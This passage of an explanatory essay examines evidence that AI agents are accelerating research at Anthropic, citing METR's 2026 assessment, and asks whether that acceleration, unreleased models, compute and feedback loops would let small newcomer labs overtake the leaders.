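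The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and decided how to score it. The solution also didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models. Small experiments run by people also sometimes give results that fail at scale, and agents that run thousands of small experiments may produce many more such results.

### Whether AI has made a lab faster

Agents can do a lot of work without making their lab's models improve any faster. As of September, Anthropic had found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, had concluded in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to speed up progress much.

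The best evidence now points to a larger effect. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which appeared on 5 November. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. On Anthropic's own index of test scores, the estimate is 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

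METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speedup. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. If so, without AI Anthropic would be improving about 1.2 times as fast as before, and AI multiplies that pace by about 1.6. In the race where newcomers start with a 50% chance, speeding up only the leaders by a factor of 1.6 lowers that chance to 38%. This is a rough illustration, because test scores can rise quickly without anyone getting closer to a fiftyfold gain.

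The faster pace also shortens the time that a newcomer could stay ahead. The Institute for Progress's estimate implied that effective compute at the frontier grows about 13 times a year. If capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, doubling the speed of progress means squaring that factor, to 169. A leader could then make up a fiftyfold gain in

log 50 / log 169 ≈ 0.76 years

or about nine months instead of eighteen, even if it never learned the newcomer's method.

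METR's result has several weaknesses. According to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), METR warns that the improvement may apply only to tasks a computer can grade, not to messier work. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. And outsiders can't check the reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

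Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removals in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints. He wrote that explaining what drives the speedup could give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster. This suggests that Anthropic has found ways of working that its competitors don't know about, which a newcomer would have to work out for itself or do without.

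Anthropic's employees think AI helps them much more than METR thinks it does. In informal polls, people using the company's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR gives these answers little weight, and had already pointed out in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on an earlier Anthropic report, that such surveys are hard to calibrate.

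But both figures could be roughly right, because a faster researcher still has to wait for the steps that haven't sped up. This is Amdahl's law, which the earlier calculation for more efficient attention also used. If AI does about 41% of the work 12 times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the work as a whole goes only 1.6 times as fast. Anthropic already has this problem, because people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. Removing this and similar delays could speed up the company's work further without any improvement in the model.

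### Models that outsiders can't use

Besides having more agents, the leading labs run some of them on models that nobody else has. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) explains that companies normally test a new model internally for months before releasing it. In August 2025, for example, OpenAI had a model that could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad but didn't plan to release it for months. As models get better at research, companies have another reason to delay release, because selling a good research assistant also helps their competitors.

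METR assessed three unreleased Anthropic models that had finished training between July and October 2026. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could reasonably conclude that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. The acceleration is clear only when the unreleased models are included. An outsider can therefore underestimate both how good the leading labs' agents are and how quickly they are improving.

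Anthropic says that the length of task a model can complete has been doubling about every four months. On that trend, a newcomer whose agents run on a model six months behind the leaders' would have agents that can handle tasks only

1 / 2^(6 / 4) ≈ 35%

as long. For small experiments this may not matter much, because the newcomer's staff can divide the work into shorter pieces. It would matter more if the leaders' agents could plan a whole research project and the newcomer's couldn't.

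Newcomers can still rent very good models, and they can run open ones on their own servers if they don't want a competitor to see their work. The agents' project on supervising stronger models cost so little that Subquadratic's $29 million in funding would pay for about 1,600 like it. A small company may also gain more from each agent than a frontier lab does, because the lab already has hundreds of programmers and the company may have five. If rented agents made newcomers three times as fast while the leaders' own agents made them five times as fast, the newcomers' chance in the race would be

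3 / (3 + 5) = 37.5%

which is much closer to the original 50% than to 17%.

The leaders could reduce this chance by keeping their best models to themselves for longer. That would cost them sales, and each lab would worry about losing customers to a rival that released its best model. But the more useful a model is for AI research, the more a lab gains by keeping it private. If the labs stopped selling their strongest research models, newcomers would have to use open models, which are already several months behind.

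### Compute and feedback

Even tireless AI agents have to wait for experiments, and large experiments need chips. If a lab spent half its time waiting for experiments that AI couldn't shorten, by Amdahl's law even infinitely fast agents could at most double its pace. This limits how much AI-run research can help the leaders, but it doesn't help newcomers overtake them, because newcomers have fewer chips for experiments. Anthropic expects that if AI systems could build their successors without people, the supply of compute would largely determine how fast they improved.

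Until now, a small group could partly make up for its lack of compute by having unusually talented people. If AI agents can do those people's work, a lab can use more compute to run more of them, and the shares of discoveries made by newcomers and leaders may come closer to their shares of compute. In the example with 100 newcomers and five leaders, the newcomers together had 29% of the compute.

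Forethought gives another reason why compute might replace talent. Gains that grow with scale are easier to notice in large experiments. At today's scale, even a badly built transformer would clearly beat an LSTM, perhaps by a factor of 100 instead of the 1,000 a good one would manage, so a researcher wouldn't need good judgement to see that the idea was promising. An agent with mediocre judgement and a large cluster could therefore find something that a brilliant person with one graphics card would miss. Larger runs may also make new kinds of gains possible, so the leaders' agents wouldn't just be using up a fixed supply. But whoever had the largest clusters would find those new gains most easily.

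A feedback loop could make the leaders' advantage grow. Better models do better research, which produces better models. Suppose one round of improvement leads to another that is q times as large, which leads to another q times as large as that, and so on. The total is

1 + q + q² + … = 1 / (1 − q)

if q is less than 1. With q at 0.5, the loop only doubles the original improvement. At 0.9 it multiplies it by ten, and if q is 1 or more, the total has no limit in this model. Discoveries tend to get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, which lowers q, while more capable agents raise it.

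Nobody has measured q well enough to tell which of these cases applies. METR saw no bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but its opinion changed several times during the assessment, and it isn't confident in the answer. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argues that an extreme acceleration may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance. It also points out that almost all information about how far AI has automated AI research comes from what companies choose to release.

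A strong loop would badly hurt newcomers that started behind, because it would turn the leaders' small advantage in research agents into a large one. A newcomer with a private method could benefit from its own loop, but only if that loop started before the leaders' had gone far. Companies that only rent the leaders' models would join each round late, after the leaders had used the new model.

### Whether agents would find a new paradigm

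Byrnes doubts that language models will make the discovery he thinks matters most. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he expects them to help researchers find the next paradigm in much the way that Google's search engine and PyTorch do. Everyone can use PyTorch on nearly the same terms. If the same is true of language models, they belong in the last row of the race table, where AI speeds up the breakthrough without changing who is likely to make it.

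A tool that completes most of a task from a short instruction differs from a search engine in important ways. But Anthropic's figures mostly describe work on language models, so Byrnes could accept them and still be right. Anthropic staff told METR that research advances mainly through AI-assisted work, not fully autonomous work, although METR saw signs that this may change soon. McCandlish summarises METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

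Anthropic has also tested its models' research judgement by asking them what they would have done next at 129 moments in real research sessions when a person had taken a wrong turn. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred the best model's suggestion to the person's in 51% of cases in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But at 127 other moments, when the person had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. So the models were useful for correcting mistakes but still much worse than good researchers at their best.

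Anthropic argues that this weakness matters less than it seems, because progress rarely depends on brilliant ideas. It says that paradigm-changing ideas, such as the transformer, arrive years apart, and that most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which is work that agents do well. This is a good argument that a newcomer won't overtake the leaders by refining language models, but it is much weaker against a newcomer with a new paradigm, since that would be one of the rare ideas the argument doesn't cover.

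Agents might also miss a new paradigm if its early versions score badly. A system like AlphaEvolve keeps the versions that score best and discards the others. Byrnes expects a brain-like system to do worse than language models until it is nearly complete. If the agents scored early versions by how well they predicted text, they would discard the right approach many times. But a scientist who believed in the theory behind it might keep working on it for ten years.

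The labs could avoid this by giving agents a different goal, such as learning a new game in as few attempts as possible. Byrnes thinks progress toward AGI will come from researchers who experiment with toy models and publish the results. Toy models take little compute, so agents can test thousands of them. Agents could also read all 100,000 papers about the brain that he considers a source of missing tricks, which no person could do. If the next paradigm needs so little compute, AI-run research might find it sooner than he expects.

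Byrnes adds that even if language models discovered the new paradigm, he isn't sure he would care, because he is mainly worried about what happens afterwards. But whose agents found it would matter a great deal to a newcomer. Someone first has to suspect that the approach is worth testing, and an outsider with an unusual theory might do that before any frontier lab. Once the labs had their own agents test it too, the outsider would have little time left, because with a fiftieth of Anthropic's compute it could run about 600 agents to Anthropic's 30,000.
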